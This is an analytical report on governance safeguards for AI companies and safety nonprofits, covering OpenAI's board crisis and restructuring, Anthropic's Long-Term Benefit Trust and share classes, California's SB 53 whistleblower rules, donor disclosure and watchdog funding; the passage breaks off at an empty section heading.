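A nonprofit's directors can often amend the purpose clause in its charter, as OpenAI's did, but in California an amendment does not necessarily let the nonprofit use assets it already owns for the new purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Los Angeles nonprofit wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics. The court held that the nonprofit had to use its assets mainly to run a hospital, however worthy the clinics were. A court would have more trouble telling when a nonprofit has stopped benefiting humanity than when it has stopped running a hospital.

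Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025. Anyone can send the attorney general a complaint, but the office doesn't have to act on it. Cases are also slow. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association in August 2020, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves, and did not win a jury verdict until February 2024. Most attorneys general are elected, so they may be too eager to sue a political opponent or too reluctant to sue a large employer.

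### Boards and conflict-of-interest rules

An independent board restrains executives because it can fire them, but whoever chooses new directors can gradually take that power away. Many nonprofit boards elect their own members. This makes a takeover by outsiders harder, but a chief executive who suggests most of the candidates can fill the board with allies in a few years.

A typical conflict-of-interest policy requires directors with a financial stake in a decision to disclose it, leave the room and not vote. At charities, tax law also penalizes insiders who take excessive payments. They owe 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if they do not repay it in time. But the board enforces most of the policy itself, so it can also grant exceptions. Enron's directors did this twice in 1999, setting aside the company's code of conduct to let its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow,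 run partnerships that did business with Enron. Fastow made tens of millions of dollars, and the partnerships helped hide the company's losses until it collapsed in 2001.

A nonprofit can make exceptions to its conflict-of-interest policy harder to grant by publishing each one with the reason for it. The policy should also cover close friendships and pending job offers.

### Restricted gifts and limits on one funder

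Donors who restrict a gift limit only how the recipient may use that money. In nearly every US state, the donor can release a charity from the restriction in writing, and a court can do so if it finds the restriction wasteful or impossible to follow. Donors often can't sue over a broken restriction unless the grant agreement gives them that right.

A lawsuit against Princeton University shows how hard enforcement can be, even for donors with a voice in managing their gift. In 1961, the Robertson family gave $35 million to prepare graduate students for careers in government. A separate foundation held the money, but Princeton appointed four of its seven trustees, who could always outvote the family. The family sued in 2002, claiming that the university had spent the money on other things. In a 2008 settlement, Princeton kept most of the fund, which had grown to several hundred million dollars,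 and paid $40 million toward the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation.

A recipient can also follow a restriction and still defeat its purpose. Suppose an institute plans to spend $2 million of its own money on safety research, and a donor gives another $1 million for the same work. The institute could move $1 million of its own money to something else and truthfully report that it spent the whole gift on safety research. The donor can prevent this by requiring the institute to still spend $2 million of its own money on the research. Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI over whether his gifts created a binding trust is a reason to put such terms in writing.

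Limiting how much of an organization's money can come from one funder directly reduces its dependence on that funder. American tax law has a similar rule, but a charity can satisfy it while getting nearly all its money from one regranter. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, many charities show that at least a third of their support comes from the public. Each private donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2 percent of total support, but grants from other broadly supported charities usually count in full.

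A nonprofit that wants real protection has to set its own limit on how much of its income comes from one funder. If it sets the cap at 40 percent and gets $1.2 million from everyone else, it can accept at most $800,000 from its largest funder. If that funder offers $2 million, the nonprofit must decline $1.2 million or raise another $1.8 million elsewhere. Few boards would do either in a lean year, and boards can usually repeal the cap by a simple vote. A more realistic rule would let the nonprofit accept the whole gift but require it to put the excess in a reserve, which would support it if the funder left.

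### Closing dates

An organization without a closing date may never have to decide whether it should still exist. The foundation now called the March of Dimes paid for research that led to a polio vaccine in 1955, and three years later it switched its focus to birth defects. It announced the change, so the revision was honest, but it neither refunded its donors nor gave them a vote on whether to continue. Atlantic Philanthropies, by contrast, decided in advance to spend all its money. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020.

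A fixed closing date makes long research projects difficult, and staff start looking for other jobs as it approaches. A renewal date is less disruptive because the organization continues if the board votes to renew it and explains why, but boards may treat that vote as a formality. In the late 1970s, about three dozen American states set expiration dates for government agencies. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies, and several states later abandoned the reviews as too expensive. A board can also delete a closing date from its charter, so a donor who cares about the date should write it into the grant agreement too.

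### Public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh its public purpose against profit, but this duty is hard to enforce. According to the Harvard chapter, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, and employees, customers and the public have no right to sue. In Delaware, shareholders must generally own at least 2 percent of the stock to sue over the balance, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Investors of that size are more likely to complain about too little profit than about too little safety.

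The legal form therefore allows directors to put safety first but hardly obliges them to. Even this permission may add little. Legal scholar Gad Weiss points out that directors of ordinary companies can already favor safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value (*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, 2026). A company can also give up the form. Since 2020, Delaware has by default required only board approval and a majority shareholder vote to do so, down from two-thirds. Elon Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it.

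A *purpose trust* holds property for a stated purpose instead of for particular people. It has no beneficiaries who could sue a bad trustee, so its creator has to name someone who can. Anthropic uses such a trust to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's lawyers have explained that the company and groups of large, long-term stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. The Harvard chapter objects that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who let the company take profitable risks.

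### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, owed its duties to the mission rather than to investors, and could fire the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it fired Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

The reaction came from people with no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Investors considered writing off their shares. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and the Harvard chapter cites an interview in which Altman said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

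Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare OpenAI's directors with those of an ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021, those directors decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel. Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's directors also got the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and many of the people most concerned about safety left (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

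The board's own mistakes may explain part of its failure. It told Microsoft about the firing only minutes before announcing it publicly, and it never gave employees a specific account of what Altman had done. Mira Murati, whom it named interim chief executive, soon joined the calls for his return. A board that had prepared its evidence and found a successor willing to stay might have kept some of the staff on its side, but OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's computers.

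### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. More than 60 organizations eventually joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion.

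Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation must have at least two directors who do not.
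- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The rule on safety decisions is stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it requires directors to ignore profit rather than balance it against other interests. But the coalition cannot enforce these commitments. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if it struggles to sell shares to the public.

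The coalition's main complaint is that the same people run both organizations. In January 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Orson Aguilar, a coalition leader, asked whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." Critics prefer the model California used in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards.

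Critics also object to how little the foundation gives away. A private foundation has to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, but this one is legally a public charity and is exempt. On assets of $130 billion, 5 percent would be $6.5 billion a year. The foundation's first large round of grants after the restructuring came to $40.5 million, or about 0.03 percent of its assets. Most of those assets are shares in OpenAI, which it might not be able to sell quickly. It has pledged $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, but has not given a timetable.

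OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defends the close connection between the foundation and the company by arguing that the foundation's stake grows as the company succeeds, which gives it more to spend on charity. Directors who sit on both boards also know what the company is doing, which could have helped in 2023, when the board seems to have badly misjudged the staff and Microsoft. The early grants also offer some evidence that the foundation does not buy silence. PICO California, a coalition member, received $450,000 with no special limits on advocacy and planned to keep pressing OpenAI.

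Taylor's argument about the size of the charity is good, but it makes the problem of control worse. A foundation that grows richer when the company sells more has a financial reason not to stop a product. To stop one, its directors would also have to overrule a decision that most of them had helped make on the company's board. The committee chair is better placed to object, but outsiders would learn more from a record of releases the committee had delayed than from its written powers. OpenAI had until October 2026 to have a second director who serves only the foundation, and anyone can check whether it met that deadline by comparing the two boards.

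### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023, before it could learn from OpenAI's failure. The company divides its votes among five classes of stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its planned public sale of shares.

| Stock | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| Class T, one share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
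| Class F, one share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent on general matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

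The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a charitable fund. By that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly 10 percent. Once they give away 80 percent of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the public's vote. It disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days.

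The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and elect one another. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore cannot directly order it to stop training a model and have to act through the directors they choose.

That power is only useful if the trustees fill their seats. Their appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined. A month later, another of their appointees resigned. The seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the website LessWrong, described the board. The vacancy left the trust with three of the six directors, short of the majority the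 charter allowed it, and in a tie the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually cast the deciding vote.

The trust's power has no expiration date, but critics have long suspected that others could take it away. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fried described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the trust. He saw this as an advantage, arguing that trustees who could lose their positions would avoid reckless decisions, and thought it made Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

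The October filing seems to have changed who can use the switch. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Fried's defense of the switch no longer fits well. He wanted investors to restrain the trustees, but the trustees are supposed to restrain the people who run the company, including the founders. The founders would still need the employees' support, so staff could protect the trust by siding with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees who join a competitor lose their voting stock, so a researcher who leaves in protest for another AI company would lose any say in the trust's future.

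Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust's terms were still secret four days before the filing. Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement as an exhibit. An investor or employee can look there for how large a vote is needed to amend it and whether the trustees must consent. These amendment rules matter more than the board majority, because a majority that others can easily abolish gives the trustees little bargaining power.

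### Staff and suppliers who hold shares

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* for the way public companies tend to abandon social commitments under pressure over their share price. The 2025 Harvard chapter applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they also gave shares, or similar claims on profit, to "superstakeholders," the chapter's term for employees and the large technology companies that supply their computing power.

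A startup has little cash, so it pays scarce engineers and suppliers partly in shares. Employees who receive only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company, but those with valuable shares gain more if a risky product succeeds. Unlike most shareholders, engineers and suppliers can also cripple the company by leaving. When they want more profit and the board wants more caution, the board may have to give in, even if its charter lets it refuse.

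Altman's dismissal put a lot of money at risk for OpenAI's employees because it endangered a planned share sale. The sale went ahead in early 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $2.8 million in the sale.

The chapter considers paying employees more if the company meets safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety. Shares that vest over three years also cannot account for a danger that appears after twenty years. Another possible remedy is cheap debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. The company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash, but few lenders may want such debt.

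The chapter's account of November 2023, which it presents as partly speculative, is open to doubt. If shares were the main motive, employees with large holdings should have been more willing to sign the letter than those with small ones. Nearly everyone signed, so the signatures don't show who feared for their shares and who trusted Altman or wanted to keep their team together. Employees could also use the same leverage to defend a mission, by threatening to leave if the company breaks a safety promise. So far, OpenAI's safety researchers have mostly left a few at a time, which is much easier for a company to survive than a mass departure.

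The argument about suppliers is harder to answer. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent with loans. Denying Google a vote does not remove the influence its funding gives it. Anthropic's best protection comes from its purchasing decisions rather than its charter. It has several suppliers, so none of them can threaten it quite as OpenAI feared Microsoft could.

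### Whether outside directors have enough leverage and expertise

Weiss asks whether governments should encourage or require other AI startups to adopt structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He does not try to judge these two companies themselves, since two are too few to generalize from. He first objects that even a perfectly public-spirited director may give in to an investor.

Suppose such a director controls a startup with one product, and a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 units. The only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing the company would have a value of 0.

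| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Director's decision under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the director accepts 5 because the alternative is 0. Nobody has corrupted the director, and a replacement with the same values would also accept 5. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist" about safety could resist all such pressure, and that such a person would also keep useful products from the public.

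But the investor would lose money by closing the company, so the threat may be a bluff. If the director refuses, society gets 15 when the investor backs down and 0 when the investor carries out the threat. If the investor carries it out with probability *q*, refusing is worth 15 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 5 whenever *q* is below two-thirds. A cash reserve or a second investor improves the director's position, because the company could survive without the first investor. A charter that forbids release without the feature might also discourage the threat, since the investor would know the director could not give in. If the investor left anyway, the public would lose a useful product, so this answer shares some of the drawback Weiss sees in fundamentalists.

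Weiss also objects that outside directors, though they have fewer conflicts of interest than founders, usually know less about the technology. They might in good faith approve a dangerous product or block a safe one. Anthropic's four current trustees are a public health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

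Outsiders can hire expertise more easily than founders can get rid of their financial interests. Anthropic's trustees could employ their own technical adviser, and its directors can read the reports of embedded evaluators such as METR. Neither group needs to test a model to ask why the company rejected an evaluator's advice. Both would still depend on the company for much of their information, so the right to see internal records is as important as the right to vote. Weiss also suggests that professionals could each serve as a safety director at several startups, which would spread the cost. Like evaluators whose clients can replace them, those professionals might then be tempted to be lenient.

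### A design for a small nonprofit

A small nonprofit doesn't need five classes of stock. Suppose the fictional Tarn Institute were starting again in 2021, with the same mission and $2 million a year in foundation grants. It could adopt these rules before any AI company offered it work.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The charter states the mission in checkable terms. Changing it takes two board votes 60 days apart, with notice to donors before the second. | Drift, and changes that donors discover too late | A two-month delay, even for a good change |
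| None of the five directors has a job, shares or a contract with an AI company. The staff choose one director and a partner university chooses another. | Capture, and an executive who fills the board with friends | Losing some candidates who know the technology best |
| Directors and senior staff list financial ties, close friendships and job talks every year. Anyone with a tie stays out of the decision, and Tarn publishes any exceptions. | Capture through individuals | A few hours a year and some awkward conversations |
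| AI companies together supply at most 20 percent of income, counting computing power at replacement cost. | Capture | Slower growth |
| Tarn keeps a reserve equal to six months' spending. | Giving in to a funder that threatens to leave | $1 million that pays for no research |
| Large donors can enforce the mission and recover unspent grants. | Drift, and concealment if donors find out about it | Legal fees and less freedom to change plans |
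| Tarn closes after five years unless the board votes to continue and publishes its reasons. | Drift | Anxious staff as the vote approaches |

The reserve and the income limit deserve priority, because independent directors can do little if the institute cannot survive a refusal. The conflict list is easy enough to adopt immediately. None of these rules would stop founders who meant to deceive from the start, since they would choose the first directors and could hide payments from them.

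The rules would not have prevented Tarn from testing chatbots in 2023. With $2 million from foundations, it could have accepted up to $500,000 a year from AI companies. The board would have had to repeal the limit to let one company supply 70 percent of Tarn's income, as one did by 2026.

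## Disclosure, whistleblowers and outside scrutiny

A board can repeal most of the safeguards it adopts, so donors, regulators and the public also need ways to check an organization from outside. They can read its filings, listen to its employees, or rely on watchdog groups and reporters. An outside check may reveal a gap between stated and operative goals, or prevent one because leaders expect someone to notice. It may also change the form the gap takes, for example if an organization stops making promises that critics could quote.

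### Whether scrutiny makes nonprofits more consistent

In *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, Brandtner (2021) tested which kinds of accountability keep nonprofits' public statements in line with their practices. The study compared how nonprofits in one large American metropolitan area described their use of businesslike management practices, such as planning and evaluation, in a survey and in five million words of text from their websites. *Managing the Magic*, apparently an earlier version, used 175 charities representative of those in the San Francisco Bay Area. A charity was embellishing if it sounded more businesslike on its website than in the survey, and downplaying its practices if it sounded less so.

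Professionalism and evaluation kept charities from embellishing their management practices, but outside ratings led charities to downplay practices they really used. Mismatches between reported and actual practices remained common, and charities with tangible missions were particularly likely to put on a show of good management. This is surprising because Meyer and Rowan expected such shows to be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the work.

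The evidence about professionalism is less settled than the evidence about ratings. In *Managing the Magic*, outside ratings predicted the direction of a mismatch better than the professionalism of a charity's leaders and staff did. The survey answers and the websites both came from the charities themselves, so a manager who exaggerated in both would have looked consistent. A charity can also describe its planning accurately while neglecting its mission. The study is therefore better evidence about how far to trust a website than about whether scrutiny keeps an organization to its purpose.

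Horvath's *Organizational supererogation and the transformation of nonprofit accountability* found a more encouraging response. The study followed 200 randomly chosen Bay Area nonprofits from 2002 to 2016, when scandals elsewhere had brought new audits, ratings and evaluations. It drew on surveys, tax returns, two rounds of interviews with directors, and interviews with accountants. The directors disliked the required measures and thought they misrepresented the work, but their organizations disclosed far more than anyone required. Some hired independent analysts and published the results whether good or bad, and many attached stories and evaluations to their tax returns. Their accountants worried that this much disclosure would invite lawsuits.

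These nonprofits believed in accountability and objected mainly to how others measured it, which may also be true of many AI safety groups. However, an organization that discloses information voluntarily decides what to include. An institute could publish forty pages about its research and omit the client that supplies most of its income.

### What lobbying and campaign reports leave out

Federal lobbying reports can reveal a hidden sponsor. Organizations and firms that employ lobbyists file them every quarter and must name any other organization that gave more than $5,000 toward the lobbying that quarter and helped plan or supervise it. The reports also list the bills and subjects the lobbyists worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and roughly how much they spent.

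Federal lobbying reports do not have to include the position the lobbyists took. If an AI company publicly supported a safety bill but privately asked senators to weaken it, its report would look the same as if it had asked them to strengthen the bill. A reviewer needs letters, proposed amendments or the recollections of legislative staff to tell the difference. The reports also leave out most campaigns to get the public to write to Congress, so a company can move its spending from meetings to advertising and appear to lobby less.

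Campaign reports name donors, but sometimes too late to inform voters. A super PAC's last report before an election covers its fundraising only up to 20 days before the vote. If it raises and spends money after that, the public may see the advertisements immediately but not learn who paid for them until weeks later. Disclosure rules also push some political money into nonprofits that do not have to name their donors.

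Even a prompt and complete filing helps only people who look at it, as OpenAI's child safety coalition showed.

### The case for donor privacy

In 1956, Alabama's attorney general sued to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organization, from operating in the state and demanded the names and addresses of its members there. Members whose names had become public elsewhere had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the NAACP could keep the list private. Many later arguments for donor privacy start from that case.

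The most important recent decision is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the same list of major donors that they send to the federal tax authority. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 on a public website. A conservative foundation and a Christian legal group sued, and organizations across the political spectrum supported them. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that California could have asked for a list when it needed one, because the state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities every year and had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling exempted every charity in the state, including those whose donors had nothing to fear.

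*Bonta* limits what a government can demand from all charities at once. Under the ruling, an attorney general can still seek one charity's donor list in an investigation, a foundation can make disclosure a condition of a grant, and a reporter can ask who paid for a study. The ruling also left the rules on campaign reports in place.

Some donors to AI safety have good reasons for privacy. An engineer at an AI company might give $2,000 to a group that criticizes the company and fear losing a promotion. Publishing the engineer's name would tell readers almost nothing about who controls the group. If the company itself gave the group $2 million, its name would be much more informative, and it would have much less reason to fear reprisals. Naming only donors who give more than a set amount protects most people like the engineer without hiding sponsors.

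Powerful organizations can also use demands for disclosure to burden their critics, as OpenAI's opponents said it did with its 2025 subpoenas. Anyone who demands disclosure should be willing to answer the same questions. A super PAC funded by AI investors has a weak claim to a small charity's full donor list if the PAC accepts money from nonprofits that keep their own donors secret.

### What SB 53 protects

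Employees may know about decisions that don't appear in any filing. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, also protects some employees who report problems. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employer may not punish them for it or use a contract to prevent it. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over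 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Directors who have seen a written warning cannot later claim they weren't told. That could prevent some gaps from growing, although a company might respond by giving fewer people jobs that the protections cover.

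SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its own safety framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A covered employee who sees the company skip a promised test can therefore report a violation of law, which before SB 53 may have been only a broken promise. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of this size, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

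Many gaps in this field would still fall outside SB 53. In 2024, people told a reporter that OpenAI had not given its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. A broken pledge of that kind is not a specific danger, and it violates the law only if the pledge is part of a safety framework. The law also does not cover disclosures to the press. Outside evaluators with desks at a developer do not seem to qualify either, because they are not its employees. Nobody yet knows how much employees use the law, because the attorney general's first yearly summary of their reports is not due until 2027.

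Staff at a small nonprofit have even less protection when they report drift. General whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and an institute can abandon its donors' priorities without breaking a law. Its board can provide some of the missing protection by adopting a policy that lets staff take concerns about the mission to an independent director, or to a donor whose grant is affected.

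### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman denied knowing about the threat to equity, but Vox then published company documents that contained it, one of which he had signed. His signature makes him responsible for what the company did, but it does not prove that he lied, because an executive can sign a document without reading it closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity and released most of them from the promise. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other terms had discouraged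 staff from going to regulators.

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. That summer, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticize the company, and that the wording had been unclear about whether signers could mention those promises. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity and was dropping them.

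The secrecy clause was worse for outsiders than the promise not to criticize. Donors and reporters can discount former staff's silence if they know about the promise, but otherwise they may take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. An organization can remove this doubt by publishing how many people such agreements bind.

### Watchdogs and the press

Watchdog groups and reporters turn scattered records into accounts that people will read, but they tend to find scandals more easily than slow changes. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, posts advisories about organizations that face serious allegations. *Examining the Efficacy of Accountability Systems in Preventing Nonprofit Misconduct* (Lamothe, Ter-Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2022) used these advisories and related press releases to identify 215 nonprofits with confirmed or alleged misconduct. An institute that had drifted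 from its stated goals over five years would probably not have been among them, because nobody would have accused it of anything.

Much of the funding for AI watchdogs comes from people with a stake in the debate over AI. In October 2026, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pledged to spend $10 million on reporting about AI by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the center as close to the AI safety movement. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that the center had committed about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. Its first new grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast, and $250,000 for NPR's coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power.

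Most of Tarbell's own money comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient supplied $23.1 million of that, or 89 percent, and Jaan Tallinn supplied 8 percent. The database draws on public sources and may miss some gifts, but not plausibly enough to make Coefficient a minor donor.

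The Tarbell Center discloses every donor who gives more than $10,000, so on this evidence it is not a front. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that there are firewalls between the donors and the center's work, and between the center and the newsrooms it funds. Kevin Roose, who hosts *Machine Gods* with Casey Newton, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's publication Platformer. The center also runs a fellowship with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom. Its *Fellowship* page lists CBS News and *TIME* among past hosts.

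A firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but it cannot make the choice of projects neutral. Tarbell's priorities include important subjects, such as leading AI companies and how they and their political allies influence American politics. But a reporter who wanted to investigate Coefficient would have to ask for money from Tarbell, which might not survive without Coefficient's funding. Training could also shape which risks reporters think are important, even if nobody edits their copy. The best evidence of independence would be a tough Tarbell-funded investigation of Coefficient or a group it supports.

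Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support, and some do. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC told readers Tarbell paid a fellow's salary and received money from the Future of Life Institute. The institute supplied about 1 percent of the money in Manifund's database. It may have been the most relevant donor for that story, but readers need to know about Coefficient to understand whom Tarbell depends on.

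The funding connection is more direct at Transformer, Tarbell's own publication. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient is its main funder and its funders have no say in its editorial decisions. Transformer has reported on where Anthropic employees' fortunes might go, a subject in which Coefficient has an obvious interest. The reporting may be excellent, but a reader should look for a second source on any claim favorable to Coefficient.

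AI companies also pay for journalism. OpenAI is adding $10 million to a fellowship program at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Half of that is product credits, and OpenAI is the only funder of this round. A newsroom that builds its work around those credits could become dependent on a company it covers. Any objection to Tarbell's grants based on the donors' interests applies at least as strongly to OpenAI's funding.

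### When organizations promise less

Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, a study in the *American Business Review*, argues that an organization may avoid adopting a formal policy on a practice when outsiders can see what it does. Without a policy, people expect less, and the organization can drop the practice later.

Desai tested this on community policing, in which officers work with residents to prevent crime, using data on a national panel of US police agencies. Agencies that used the practices more were more likely to have formal policies on them. That link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures, as the theory predicts for organizations that need flexibility. Desai also expected powerful outsiders to push agencies to turn common practices into policy, but found no support for that.

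The pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. A police chief who answers to a mayor, a union and several neighborhood groups might want a policy but be unable to get them to agree on the wording. Police agencies are also very different from AI laboratories. Still, SB 53 gives AI companies a similar incentive. A developer can now face a penalty for breaking a promise to delay any model that fails a particular test, but probably not for breaking a promise to "consider appropriate measures." Companies already used such phrases before the law took effect, but it may make the habit worse.

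A reviewer can reduce this incentive by looking at conduct as well as documents. An institute that always publishes its results deserves credit even if it has no publication policy. It should get more credit if it commits to continuing.

### When rules defeat their purpose

In Wijen's account of opaque fields, organizations fail to carry out a policy because they don't pay attention to it, don't want to follow it, or don't know how. Clear rules, strong incentives and shared "best practices" help with all three problems, but they can also defeat the policy's goal, as with sustainability labels.

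Suppose a funder requires an evaluator to publish every finding within 30 days. The rule makes it hard to hide bad findings, and anyone can check the dates. But the evaluator could comply fully and still become less useful, because researchers may avoid slow investigations, and a flaw that takes a company three months to fix might become public while attackers can still use it.

Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the research it cites on sustainability standards is mixed, with some studies finding benefits and others little or no effect. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) offers some direct evidence. It compares two mining companies, a water company and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews with managers and 70 reports, articles and websites. One mining company and the water company studied local conditions and adapted their social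 programs to them. These programs achieved their goals more often than those of the other two companies, which standardized their programs across the company.

Four companies are too few to show that experimenting caused the difference, and the researchers judged success partly by the opinions of managers and beneficiaries. They also note that a company that keeps adapting its methods is harder for outsiders to monitor than one that follows the same procedure everywhere. A dishonest organization could break any rule and claim it was experimenting.

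Wijen suggests designing rules to address the whole problem, getting organizations to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing special rules for unusual settings. A donor could similarly let the evaluator miss the 30-day deadline if it publishes the reason and a new date. Dick and Coule's *Non-Conformance with Regulatory Codes in the Non-Profit Sector* gives this some support. Charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify departing from accepted rules that did not work, according to a summary by Athanasopoulou and colleagues.

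### When oversight grows and control does not

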